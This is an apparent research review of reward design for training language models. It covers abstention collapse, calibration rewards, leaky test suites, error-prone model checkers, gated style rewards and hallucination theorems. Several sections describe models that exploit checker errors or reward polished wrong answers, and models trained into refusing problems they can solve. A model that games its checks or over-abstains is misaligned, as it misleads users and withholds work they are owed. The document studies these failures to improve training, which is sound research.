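The threshold also moves, because $p$ can improve during training. On one set of logic puzzles with a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty first dropped sharply in all four runs. But $p$ rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1, and the models ended 68% to 85% honest. In a control, honest attempts received the same average reward, but at random, whether or not they were valid, and all four runs collapsed. The check therefore helps by rewarding improvement at the task, provided that the model improves before it stops making honest attempts.

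The collapsed models still held information about the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, but their answers no longer reflected it. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training, and on the easier logic puzzles it could still separate the two kinds afterwards.

### Rewards that teach a model to stop answering

In the school mathematics runs, the unchecked claim is "I don't know", and a collapse means that the model outputs it even for problems it can solve. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. Adding $c$ to all three gives $b = c$ and $r = 1 + c$, so the condition $pr/b > 1$ becomes $p > c/(1 + c)$. This is the threshold from the guessing argument, but here $p$ is the model's average accuracy over all the problems, not its chance of getting a particular one right.

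Before training, the model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, which puts the critical penalty at 2.34. It abstained on 2% of new problems at that stage. The table shows how often it abstained on new problems after 100 steps.

| Penalty $c$ | Confidence needed | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
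| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model kept answering because its accuracy soon rose past 75%. At 9.38, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which a rational test-taker would have answered. This penalty is close to the 9 that Kalai and colleagues suggest for a 90% confidence target, so a sensible penalty for grading a test can be a poor one for training a small model.

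Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how this can happen despite a KL penalty. Let $v$ be the log-odds that the model answers, $v_0$ their starting value and $\sigma(v)$ the probability of answering. A training step changes $v$ in proportion to

$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1 - \sigma(v)\big)\,\big[\,q - (1 - q)\,c - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

The last term is the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. The factor in front multiplies both this pull and the reward. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so once the model has nearly stopped answering, the penalty barely pulls it back.

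If the log-odds of answering were independent for each question, the model would still learn to answer the easy ones. It collapses into abstention only if answering everything would lose points on average and the questions share parameters, so that losses on hard questions also make it answer easy ones less often. Che and colleagues found that training made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could still solve within ten steps.

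Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which causes another problem once answers become rare. Each group then contains at most one answer, and the division gives that answer's advantage the same size whatever the penalty was. The effective penalty becomes 1 and the threshold 50%, even if the designer chose 4.5 and 82%.

Several methods train directly on three-level rewards, including TruthRL, by Wei, Yang and others, according to Che and colleagues. The results depend on the penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov report that Mohamadi and colleagues saw temporary excessive abstention under one penalty and a collapse into complete abstention under a harsher one. Song and colleagues instead added unsolvable maths problems to the training set and rewarded refusal only on those, which restored refusals that ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced. Their method requires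 knowing in advance which problems are unsolvable.

### What the KL penalty and early stopping contribute

The binary retrieval-augmented reward gives "I don't know" a score of 1, the same as a correct answer. In the notation of Bottman and Oblomkov, $r = b = 1$, so the ratio is $p$ and can't exceed 1. Dividing by the standard deviation can't reverse this, because no answer scores higher than abstaining. Under their rule, training should push the model towards abstaining on every question, yet Qwen3-8B still answered 45% of PopQA questions.

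Chen and colleagues credit a moderate KL penalty. They argue that the easiest way to earn the reward without changing much is to keep answers that are right and replace those that are wrong with "I don't know". This works if the model can tell the two apart. Suppose it can't do so for a set of questions, and its answers to them are right with probability $q$. The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective then multiplies the odds of answering by

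$$e^{-(1-q)/\beta}.$$

Qwen3-8B was trained with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.001$ and initially answered about 92% of PopQA questions. At the ideal solution, it would abstain more than half the time unless $q$ were above about 99.8%. The trained model got only 40.2% of its attempted answers right, so training must have ended far from that solution. The school mathematics runs that collapsed into abstention used the same KL penalty.

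The penalty still affects how the model behaves during training. In a test of different penalty strengths, a value of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses that avoided errors but scored worse on AlpacaEval, while 0.003 prevented this. The main run with the 8B model also used 0.001 but did not have this problem, so something else must have prevented it.

Early stopping is probably part of the reason the losses on the ten general-ability benchmarks were small. Chen and colleagues ended training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of them. The VeriScore model nevertheless lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval. Either the rule did not apply to that run, in which case the comparison favours the binary reward, or the loss had already occurred by the checkpoint that triggered the stop.

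Two features of the set-up may also have slowed the drift. The original model rarely said "I don't know", so few groups would have contained an abstention to reinforce. The training requests also came from ordinary chats, so the model mostly learned to abstain on short questions indirectly. Longer training without early stopping would show whether the balance lasts. A designer could also give "I don't know" a fixed reward between 0 and 1. A reward of 0.5, for example, would make answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. However, the mathematics runs show that such a threshold must suit the model's current accuracy.

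### Rewards for stated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and state its confidence, and that abstention take place only in use, when software withholds answers below a chosen confidence. An earlier method, RLCR, trains models in nearly this way. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and then state a confidence $\hat{q}$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

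$$R = z - (\hat{q} - z)^2.$$

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is highest at $\hat{q} = q$, where it equals

$$q - q(1 - q) = q^2.$$

This grows with $q$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another common way to reward honest probabilities, lacks this property. If it replaced the squared term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported, would earn $0.5 - \ln 2 \approx -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

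Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is what random guessing would score.

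| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error without a KL penalty, though it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It also slightly outperformed a separate confidence model, which requires running two large models. On mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

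A model can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it stated 62% confidence on every question, it would have almost no calibration error here, but its confidence would be useless for deciding when to abstain. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the correctness reward alone, so most of RLCR's improvement on that measure could come from no longer claiming certainty. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence is somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but abstaining below a confidence cut-off would still let through many errors and withhold many right answers.

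On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration error of 0.21 also means a user who accepts only answers with a stated confidence above 90% can't count on 90% of them being right. Using questions with known answers to set the cut-off, as conformal methods do for images, would give a more reliable error rate, as long as new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

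## What a partial check leaves uncorrected

Every reward for factual answers depends on a check that the answer is right. Some researchers consider such checks almost impossible to exploit. In a December 2025 post, republished as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Andrej Karpathy describes verifiable rewards as "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", which allow much longer training than preference rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites a survey that makes a similar claim, on the grounds that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

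The claim would hold if the check measured what people want, covered the whole output and was always correct. An exact-answer check on 17 × 24 comes close to meeting these conditions if the user wants only the number, but checks for most tasks fall further short.

### Tests that pass faulty programs

A program can pass its tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover. To measure how this affects training, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task.

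With the original tests, training rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set of tests. Zhang found that about 48% of these programs were genuinely wrong, while the rest failed only because of quirks in the tests. The share of faulty programs among those rewarded did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already produced the same errors. At this small scale, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did no measurable harm to the model's ability, since models trained with the two sets of tests finished within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks.

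A program can also pass every test without being what people want. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for real software problems, along with human-written fixes, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, all of which their projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automated tests.

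Some of those fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written, so fewer than half had functional faults. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dates from 2025.

### Text outside the checked answer

An exact-answer check ignores the working, so a model could write that 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, add the two and earn the full reward for 408. Training would then make both false steps more likely, along with the correct result. A check can also leave out a whole type of answer, such as "I don't know". The ratio $pr/b$ from the previous section then determines whether training favours that type of answer.

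A similar gap exists when a model describes an image before answering a question about it. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight image-reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five benchmarks of visual perception. In one example, when asked whether a photograph of a juice stall showed a cup, the original model answered no. The reasoning model wrote that no cup was visible but that a juice stall would probably have cups, and answered yes.

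Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning models paid less attention to the image and more to the instructions, and that attention to the image fell further as the reasoning grew longer. They also lengthened or shortened the reasoning by shifting the models' internal activations. As the reasoning grew longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths on perception tasks than on mathematics. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy.

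The study shows that visual accuracy can decline as reasoning improves, but it doesn't show that unchecked text is the cause. Models trained only with reinforcement learning did better on perception than those that first learned from worked examples, so some of the decline probably came from the examples. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once checking only the answer and once checking the description too.

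### Checkers that make mistakes

When answers vary too much for a fixed rule, developers often use a language model as the checker. Cai and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker on answers to 500 mathematics problems:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Language model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

The rule-based checker rejected 0.028672, for example, because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625. The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so they understate how readily the language model accepted wrong ones. At least 81 of the answers were right, so the model accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones. According to *Checking the Checkers*, model-based checkers usually lean towards accepting answers, but one model in the review accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right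 ones.

Training can still work with an unreliable checker if the errors are random. Suppose it accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones. A right answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.4$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, right answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4. Training still favours right answers, but the signal is 40% as strong as with a perfect check. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers. In one experiment in the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on a mathematics benchmark with correct rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

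Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model may learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, planting one such error in the checker left final accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Such an error does this harm only if the model can find and repeat it, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the damage.

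The choice of checker can matter a lot even without a planted error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs, using other language models' verdicts as the reward. The best score on real tests was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper notes that a checker can accept most correct programs and still provide a poor reward.

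### Errors that people find hard to spot

Even a perfect check of correctness treats all errors alike, although a reader can catch some far more easily than others. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, built a dataset of 2,728 image questions to train models with this difference in mind. Five volunteers had 20 seconds each to judge whether a claim matched its image. The researchers then sorted the items into three groups:

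- 1,114 contain an obvious error, which at least 80% of the volunteers caught.
- 715 contain an elusive error. At most 40% caught it, or 60% did but the median response took more than 12 seconds.
- 899 contain no false claim.

For a photograph of a boat, for instance, 80% of the volunteers rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

Their training method, DAPO-V, extends DAPO, a relative of GRPO that discards questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. If a share $a$ of the volunteers judged an item correctly, it has a weight of $w = 1 - a$. An answer then earns

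$$R = C - \frac{\lambda}{p_H}\, w\,(1 - C),$$

where $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_H$ is the share of training questions with volunteer data. A right answer always earns 1. With $\lambda/p_H = 1$, a wrong answer costs 0.8 on the boat's material but only 0.2 on the sky.

The multiplier $\lambda$ adapts during training. Pang and colleagues define the risk $L$ as the average over the questions with volunteer data, where a wrong answer counts as $w$ and a right one as 0. They set a budget $\delta$ for it, and after each round of training they update

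$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(\tilde{L} - \delta),$$

where $\tilde{L}$ is a smoothed estimate of the risk and $\lambda$ stays between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore grows while the risk is over budget and shrinks once it is under. They estimate the risk before DAPO discards any questions, since otherwise those that the model always gets wrong would not count. They also skip the usual division by the standard deviation, which would cancel the weights.

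Ten people judged 100 false sentences from each version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B against the images, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Training | Accuracy, obvious items | Accuracy, elusive items | False sentences detected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.38% | 32.72% | 70.0% | 12.39 s |
| Accuracy reward (DAPO) | 80.63% | 56.82% | 60.0% | 13.15 s |
| DAPO-V | 81.98% | 65.13% | 77.2% | 11.84 s |

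The accuracy reward made the model more accurate but its remaining errors harder to spot. The share of answers with unnoticed errors may still have fallen. Across all the questions, the error rate fell from 39% before training to 23% with the accuracy reward and 21% with DAPO-V. If people detected these errors at the same rates as in the human test, undetected errors would make up about 12% of answers before training, 9% with the accuracy reward and 5% with DAPO-V. These estimates are rough because the human test used free descriptions instead of answers to the questions.

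DAPO-V's reward does not compare one wrong answer with another, so it can't directly teach the model to make its errors easier to see. It puts more weight on questions where people miss errors, so the remaining errors are probably easier to spot because fewer of them are subtle. For this model, a fixed weight reached 63.81% on elusive items, so most of the gain over DAPO came from the weighting, and the adaptive multiplier added little. The multiplier helped two smaller Qwen models more, by about 3.5 and 4 points over the better of two fixed weights.

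The human test was small and used a prompt that called for bold guesses about unclear details, which produces more errors than ordinary use would. The correctness check is also imperfect because a 9-billion-parameter language model judges any answer that doesn't exactly match the reference.

### Adding style to the score or gating it

A correctness check gives no credit for a clear explanation, so developers may want to bring back some preference reward. Let $q$ be a style score between 0 and 1 and $k$ its weight. One option is to add it to the correctness score, and another is to count it only if the answer passes the check, which acts as a gate:

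$$R_{\text{sum}} = C + kq, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = C\,(1 + kq).$$

The table applies both to the earlier answers to 17 × 24, with their preference rewards as style scores and $k = 2$.

| Answer | Style | Sum | Advantage | Gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, with almost no explanation | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.22 | 1.4 | +0.63 |
| 418, confident and neatly laid out | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.65 | 0 | −0.97 |
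| 398, muddled | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.53 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 408, clearly explained | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.09 | 2.0 | +1.31 |

The sum scores the polished wrong answer higher than the plain right one, so training would make 418 more likely. The gate makes both wrong answers less likely and still scores the clearer of the two right answers higher. Real reward models can give high scores to polished errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, well-structured but wrong answer that one reward model placed in the 99.8th percentile.

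With a weight $k$ below 1, the sum could never rank a wrong answer above a right one. But a small weight doesn't help if every answer in the group is wrong, as often happens on hard questions. The rewards then differ only in the style term, and GRPO cancels $k$ when it divides by the standard deviation, so the most polished wrong answer gets the same boost at $k = 0.01$ as at $k = 2$. With the gate, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

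*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) keeps the preference scores of right and wrong answers in separate ranges, so no wrong answer can outrank a right one. The model still learns from groups of answers that are all wrong. The paper argues that the reward model is usually informative, since it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. But when every answer is wrong, the method can still favour the more polished ones.

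*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared adding a quality score to the correctness reward with gating that score on correctness, using mathematics problems. The quality score measured the reasoning process, not style. The gate reached 45.65% accuracy, a softer gate that gave wrong answers some reward reached 41.30%, and the sum reached 39.13%. Under the sum, 34.2% of wrong answers received high scores for their reasoning. The dataset has only 151 problems, 105 of them for training, so the gap between the gate and the sum is only three of the remaining 46 problems. Another limitation is that a language model judged both correctness and quality.

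Other results also show problems with adding rewards together. In Verma's training runs, a summed reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and Verma fixed this by giving bonuses for good behaviour only when the answer was correct. *VeriGate* (2026) found that always mixing a correctness reward with scores for individual steps worked less well than using a gate. The super-resolution reward that combined pixel error with MUSIQ was also a sum, and it greatly increased false content.

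A gate is only as reliable as its check. If the checker wrongly accepts 418, that answer also gets the style bonus. The false working that reached 408 through 350 and 58 would pass too, and a persuasive layout would raise its reward.

Some tasks, such as generating images from text, have no single right answer to check. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses detectors of known faults as vetoes instead. If $z$ is the preference reward and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the image receives

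$$\bar{z} = z - v \max(z, 0).$$

A faulty image with a preference reward of 0.8 gets 0, and a faulty image with a reward of −0.3 stays at −0.3. Avoiding a fault earns nothing extra, so the detectors don't become new targets for the model to exploit. But an image with a fault that the detectors miss keeps its full preference reward.

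## What imaging teaches about preference-trained language models

Preference-trained language models and photo-sharpening networks can both fail by filling gaps in their input with whatever scores well. Imaging researchers have a fairly complete theory of those gaps. Whether it helps with language models depends on how closely the two problems correspond.

Suppose a user gives a model a newspaper article saying that a town's library opened in the autumn of 1932, and asks for the exact date. A check against the article would catch "14 June 1932", which contradicts it. "14 October 1932" would pass, but so would every other date that autumn, just as (2, 8) and (8, 2) both agree with a camera reading of 5. If people like precise answers, a preference reward may favour an invented date over "autumn 1932".

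| In imaging | In a language model | What carries over | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Prompt and supplied sources | Both rule out some outputs | A prompt also contains instructions, and a source can be mistaken |
| Null space | Claims that the prompt and sources leave open | Agreement with the input can't settle them | A model can leave a claim out, but an image needs a value at every pixel |
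| Quality score | Preference reward | A false output can score well | People who compare answers can look up the facts |
| Data consistency | Agreement with the sources | It catches contradictions | It takes a judgement of meaning, not a calculation |
| Posterior samples | Repeated answers | Their spread shows how much the model's output varies | Answers with different wording can mean the same thing |

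The null space is the weakest of the parallels between imaging and language models. An image prior captures what images generally look like, so it can't determine which pixel of a particular picture was brighter. But a language model may have learned the library's exact opening date during training, so a claim that the supplied source leaves open is not always a guess.

### Text has no forward operator

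An MRI network can enforce agreement with the scanner's measurements because its designers know what the scanner would record from any given image. The equivalent for text would be a function that takes the facts about the library and returns the article a journalist would write. Nobody has such a function, so a program can't compute the smallest change that would make an answer agree with its source. Developers instead use a second model to check whether the source contradicts the answer, and these models make mistakes, as the model-based checkers for mathematics did.

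Errors in the input are also harder to handle for language models than in imaging. A scanner's noise level indicates how much disagreement to tolerate, but if one article gives 1932 and another 1934, no formula determines how much weight each deserves. Simulating missing information is easier to adapt to language models. Imaging researchers degrade known pictures to test their methods, and Damani and colleagues did something similar when they removed necessary paragraphs from some of their questions.

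### Several answers can be true

A scan has one true image, but a request to name a French river has dozens of right answers. An error measure for text therefore has to accept a set of answers. Exact-answer checks avoid the problem by using only questions with one right answer.

Text can also be vague without being false. The lowest-error output for the two-pixel camera is (5, 5), which matches neither of the possible images. "Autumn 1932" also avoids choosing between possibilities, but it is true whichever autumn day is right. A language model can avoid both an output that can't be right and a risky guess by giving a less specific answer, but it will learn to do so only if training rewards such answers.

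### Maximising a score instead of matching a distribution

The perception-distortion theorem concerns systems whose outputs are meant to match the distribution of real signals. Preference training instead trains a model to get high scores, with a KL penalty that discourages it from moving far from a reference model.

Suppose viewers of the two-pixel images give (8, 2) a score of 1 and (2, 8) a score of 0.9, and training starts from a sampler that returns each half of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of (8, 2) by $e^5$, or about 148, so the system returns it more than 99% of the time. Its average error stays at 18, but its total variation distance from the real images rises from 0 to almost 0.5. A system at a distance of 0.5 can have an error as low as 13.5.

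This system became less realistic without becoming more accurate, which the theorem does not require. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that preference-trained language models must produce false statements. The damage in this example comes from the score and the weak penalty, both of which a developer can change.

### A trade-off theorem for translation

In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) extend Blau and Michaeli's theorem from imaging to machine translation, where the source text fixes most of the meaning and human translations can serve as references. They note that translation is still not reconstruction, because the input and output are in different languages.

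Their measure of accuracy compares a translation $y^c$ with the source $x$, a reference translation $y^r$ or both. Naturalness is the closeness between the distribution of the system's outputs, $Q_y$, and a distribution $R_y$ of ordinary text in the target language. The best accuracy at a naturalness of at least $N$ is

$$A(N) = \max_{Q_{y|x}} \left\{ -\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x, y^r, y^c)\right] \right\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N.$$

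Flamich and colleagues prove that $A(N)$ never rises as $N$ grows, and that it is concave if $D$ is convex in its first argument. As with images, this alone does not establish a conflict. To establish one, they argue that what counts as natural English should not depend on the source language. The most accurate system's outputs do depend on it, so they would match natural English exactly only by coincidence.

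That argument depends heavily on the choice of $R_y$. Perfect translations of German local newspapers would differ from ordinary English text because they mention more German towns, which has nothing to do with style. Flamich and colleagues leave the choice to the evaluator, who could reduce this effect by comparing texts on similar subjects.

In their example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" becomes "My teacher is nice", which sounds natural but no longer shows that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds odd. Unlike a sharpened image, which adds detail, the natural translation leaves one out. Translating "my teacher" into German is closer to the two-pixel camera, because the translator usually has to choose between *Lehrer* and *Lehrerin* even if the English text doesn't indicate the teacher's gender.

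The theorem helps explain why training a weak translation system for accuracy also makes it more fluent, while training a strong one further on the same metric can make it less fluent. Flamich and colleagues report this trade-off between accuracy and fluency among systems submitted to the WMT24 translation competition. The imaging theorem remains only an analogy for open questions, which may have no source text or single reference answer.

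### Why calibrated models state false facts

The best-known theorem about false statements in text, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), starts from gaps in the training data. It concerns a model that generates statements without a prompt. The model is calibrated if the statements it generates with any given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. Calibration here refers to how often statements appear, not to the confidence a model reports.

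The argument depends on facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The number of such facts divided by the number of training documents, $\widehat{MF}$, estimates the chance that the next fact from the same source will be new. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about that much probability in total. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on false statements. For $n$ training documents, the simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

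$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Mis}$ measures the departure from calibration, $|F|$ is the number of possible true statements, and $|H|$ is the number of possible false ones. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about what people had for lunch. With a million posts, an $\widehat{MF}$ of one half, and a million false statements for every true one, a calibrated model must write false statements at least 49% of the time.

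The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document contains at most one fact, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A weaker version of the last assumption only limits how much more likely one unseen statement can be than the average. The equal-likelihood assumption suits facts such as what someone ate for lunch, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. The bound also gives no reason to expect invented references to books and articles, since most publications appear in the training data several times. Kalai and Vempala stress that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

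The errors here have a different cause from those in the perception-distortion theorem, so this result is not a text version of it. Under these assumptions, a model that matched the distribution of real text exactly would be calibrated and would never state a false fact. A real model falls short of this because it was trained on only a sample of that text. An image sampler, by contrast, can use the exact distribution of real images and still be wrong half the time, because the measurement has lost information.

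Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem in 2025 to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know". For each prompt $c$, let $V_c$ be the set of valid responses and $E_c$ the set of errors. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta.$$

The term $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the error rate of a classifier that calls a response valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors. Generating valid answers is thus at least as hard as recognising them. This version allows several true answers, as long as false ones far outnumber them. $\delta$ measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold. Pretraining tends to make it small, since otherwise rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would improve the training score.

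There is a more specific bound for birthdays. If 20% of 100 million training examples concern a person whose birthday appears only once, a calibrated model must give false birthdays at least 18% of the time. This bound applies only to base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would make no errors but would be badly calibrated.

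Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid false facts. They define a model's innovation rate $g(U)$ as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. If there are at most $K$ facts in total and all $|U|$ unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then with at least 99% probability the rate of false statements $g(H)$ satisfies

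$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{100K}{|U|}\right).$$

With 10,000 unseen statements for every fact, at least 99% of a model's new statements would be false, whether or not it was calibrated. It could avoid all false statements only by never producing anything new. The framework includes no way to tell which new statements are true, and Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could break the link between producing new statements and producing false ones. They tested the idea on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the test is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

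In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the original theorem with data they controlled. When they trained simple word-pair models on facts about films, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. They also fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training made the model less calibrated and cut its false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the start of training cut false statements by 8% to 10%, while repetition at the end increased them. The experiments therefore support the theorem's direction in small models, but the effect of repetition depends on the model, and repetition may make a model favour the repeated facts.

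### Calibration after preference training

Ordinary post-training may already reduce false statements while making models less calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often they were right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theorem, since post-training also reduced hallucination. The evidence fits the theorem only loosely, because OpenAI measured confidence in four given options, while the theorem concerns how often a model generates particular statements. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the preference reward from other changes during training.

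Under the KL-penalised objective, a preference reward could reduce calibration even when it favours the answer more likely to be right. Suppose a model gives one answer with a probability of 70% and another with 30%, and over many such questions the first is right 70% of the time. If the reward for the first answer is higher by $\ln 3$, then at $\beta = 0.5$ its odds rise ninefold and its probability reaches 95%. That answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model has become overconfident.

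Newer experiments suggest that calibration depends more on the choice of reward than on reinforcement learning itself. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only correctness worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks, and that rewarding accurate confidence as well improved it. Because they studied stated confidence and correctness rewards, their results do not show how much calibration current chat models lose through preference training.

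### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Repeated answers can reveal some uncertainty even when a model doesn't state it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of disagreement to detect confabulations, their term for arbitrary and incorrect answers. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
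2. Use a second model to group the answers that mean the same thing, by testing whether each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$.

If five out of ten answers date the library to 1932, three to 1930 and two to 1934, the semantic entropy is 1.03. If all ten give 1932 in different words, it is 0, whereas counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 and wrongly indicate uncertainty. This is an improvement on a pixel-by-pixel uncertainty map, which can show harmless differences in texture as strongly as a possible lesion. But semantic entropy would still be misleading for the request to name a river, since ten different French rivers would also give 2.30.

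According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than measures based on individual token probabilities. Declining to answer when entropy was high also improved accuracy.

A model that gives the same false answer every time has an entropy of 0, just as a sampler that always returns (8, 2) produces a blank uncertainty map. To measure how much this matters, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared each model's most likely answer with 15 random samples and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. The table gives the AUROC ranges for four models on science and trivia questions (0.5 is chance).

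| Detection method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

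Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, so it is more informative that the other methods also did worse on them. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much less common with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. These experiments are direct evidence that in language models, as in imaging, agreement among samples does not prove accuracy.

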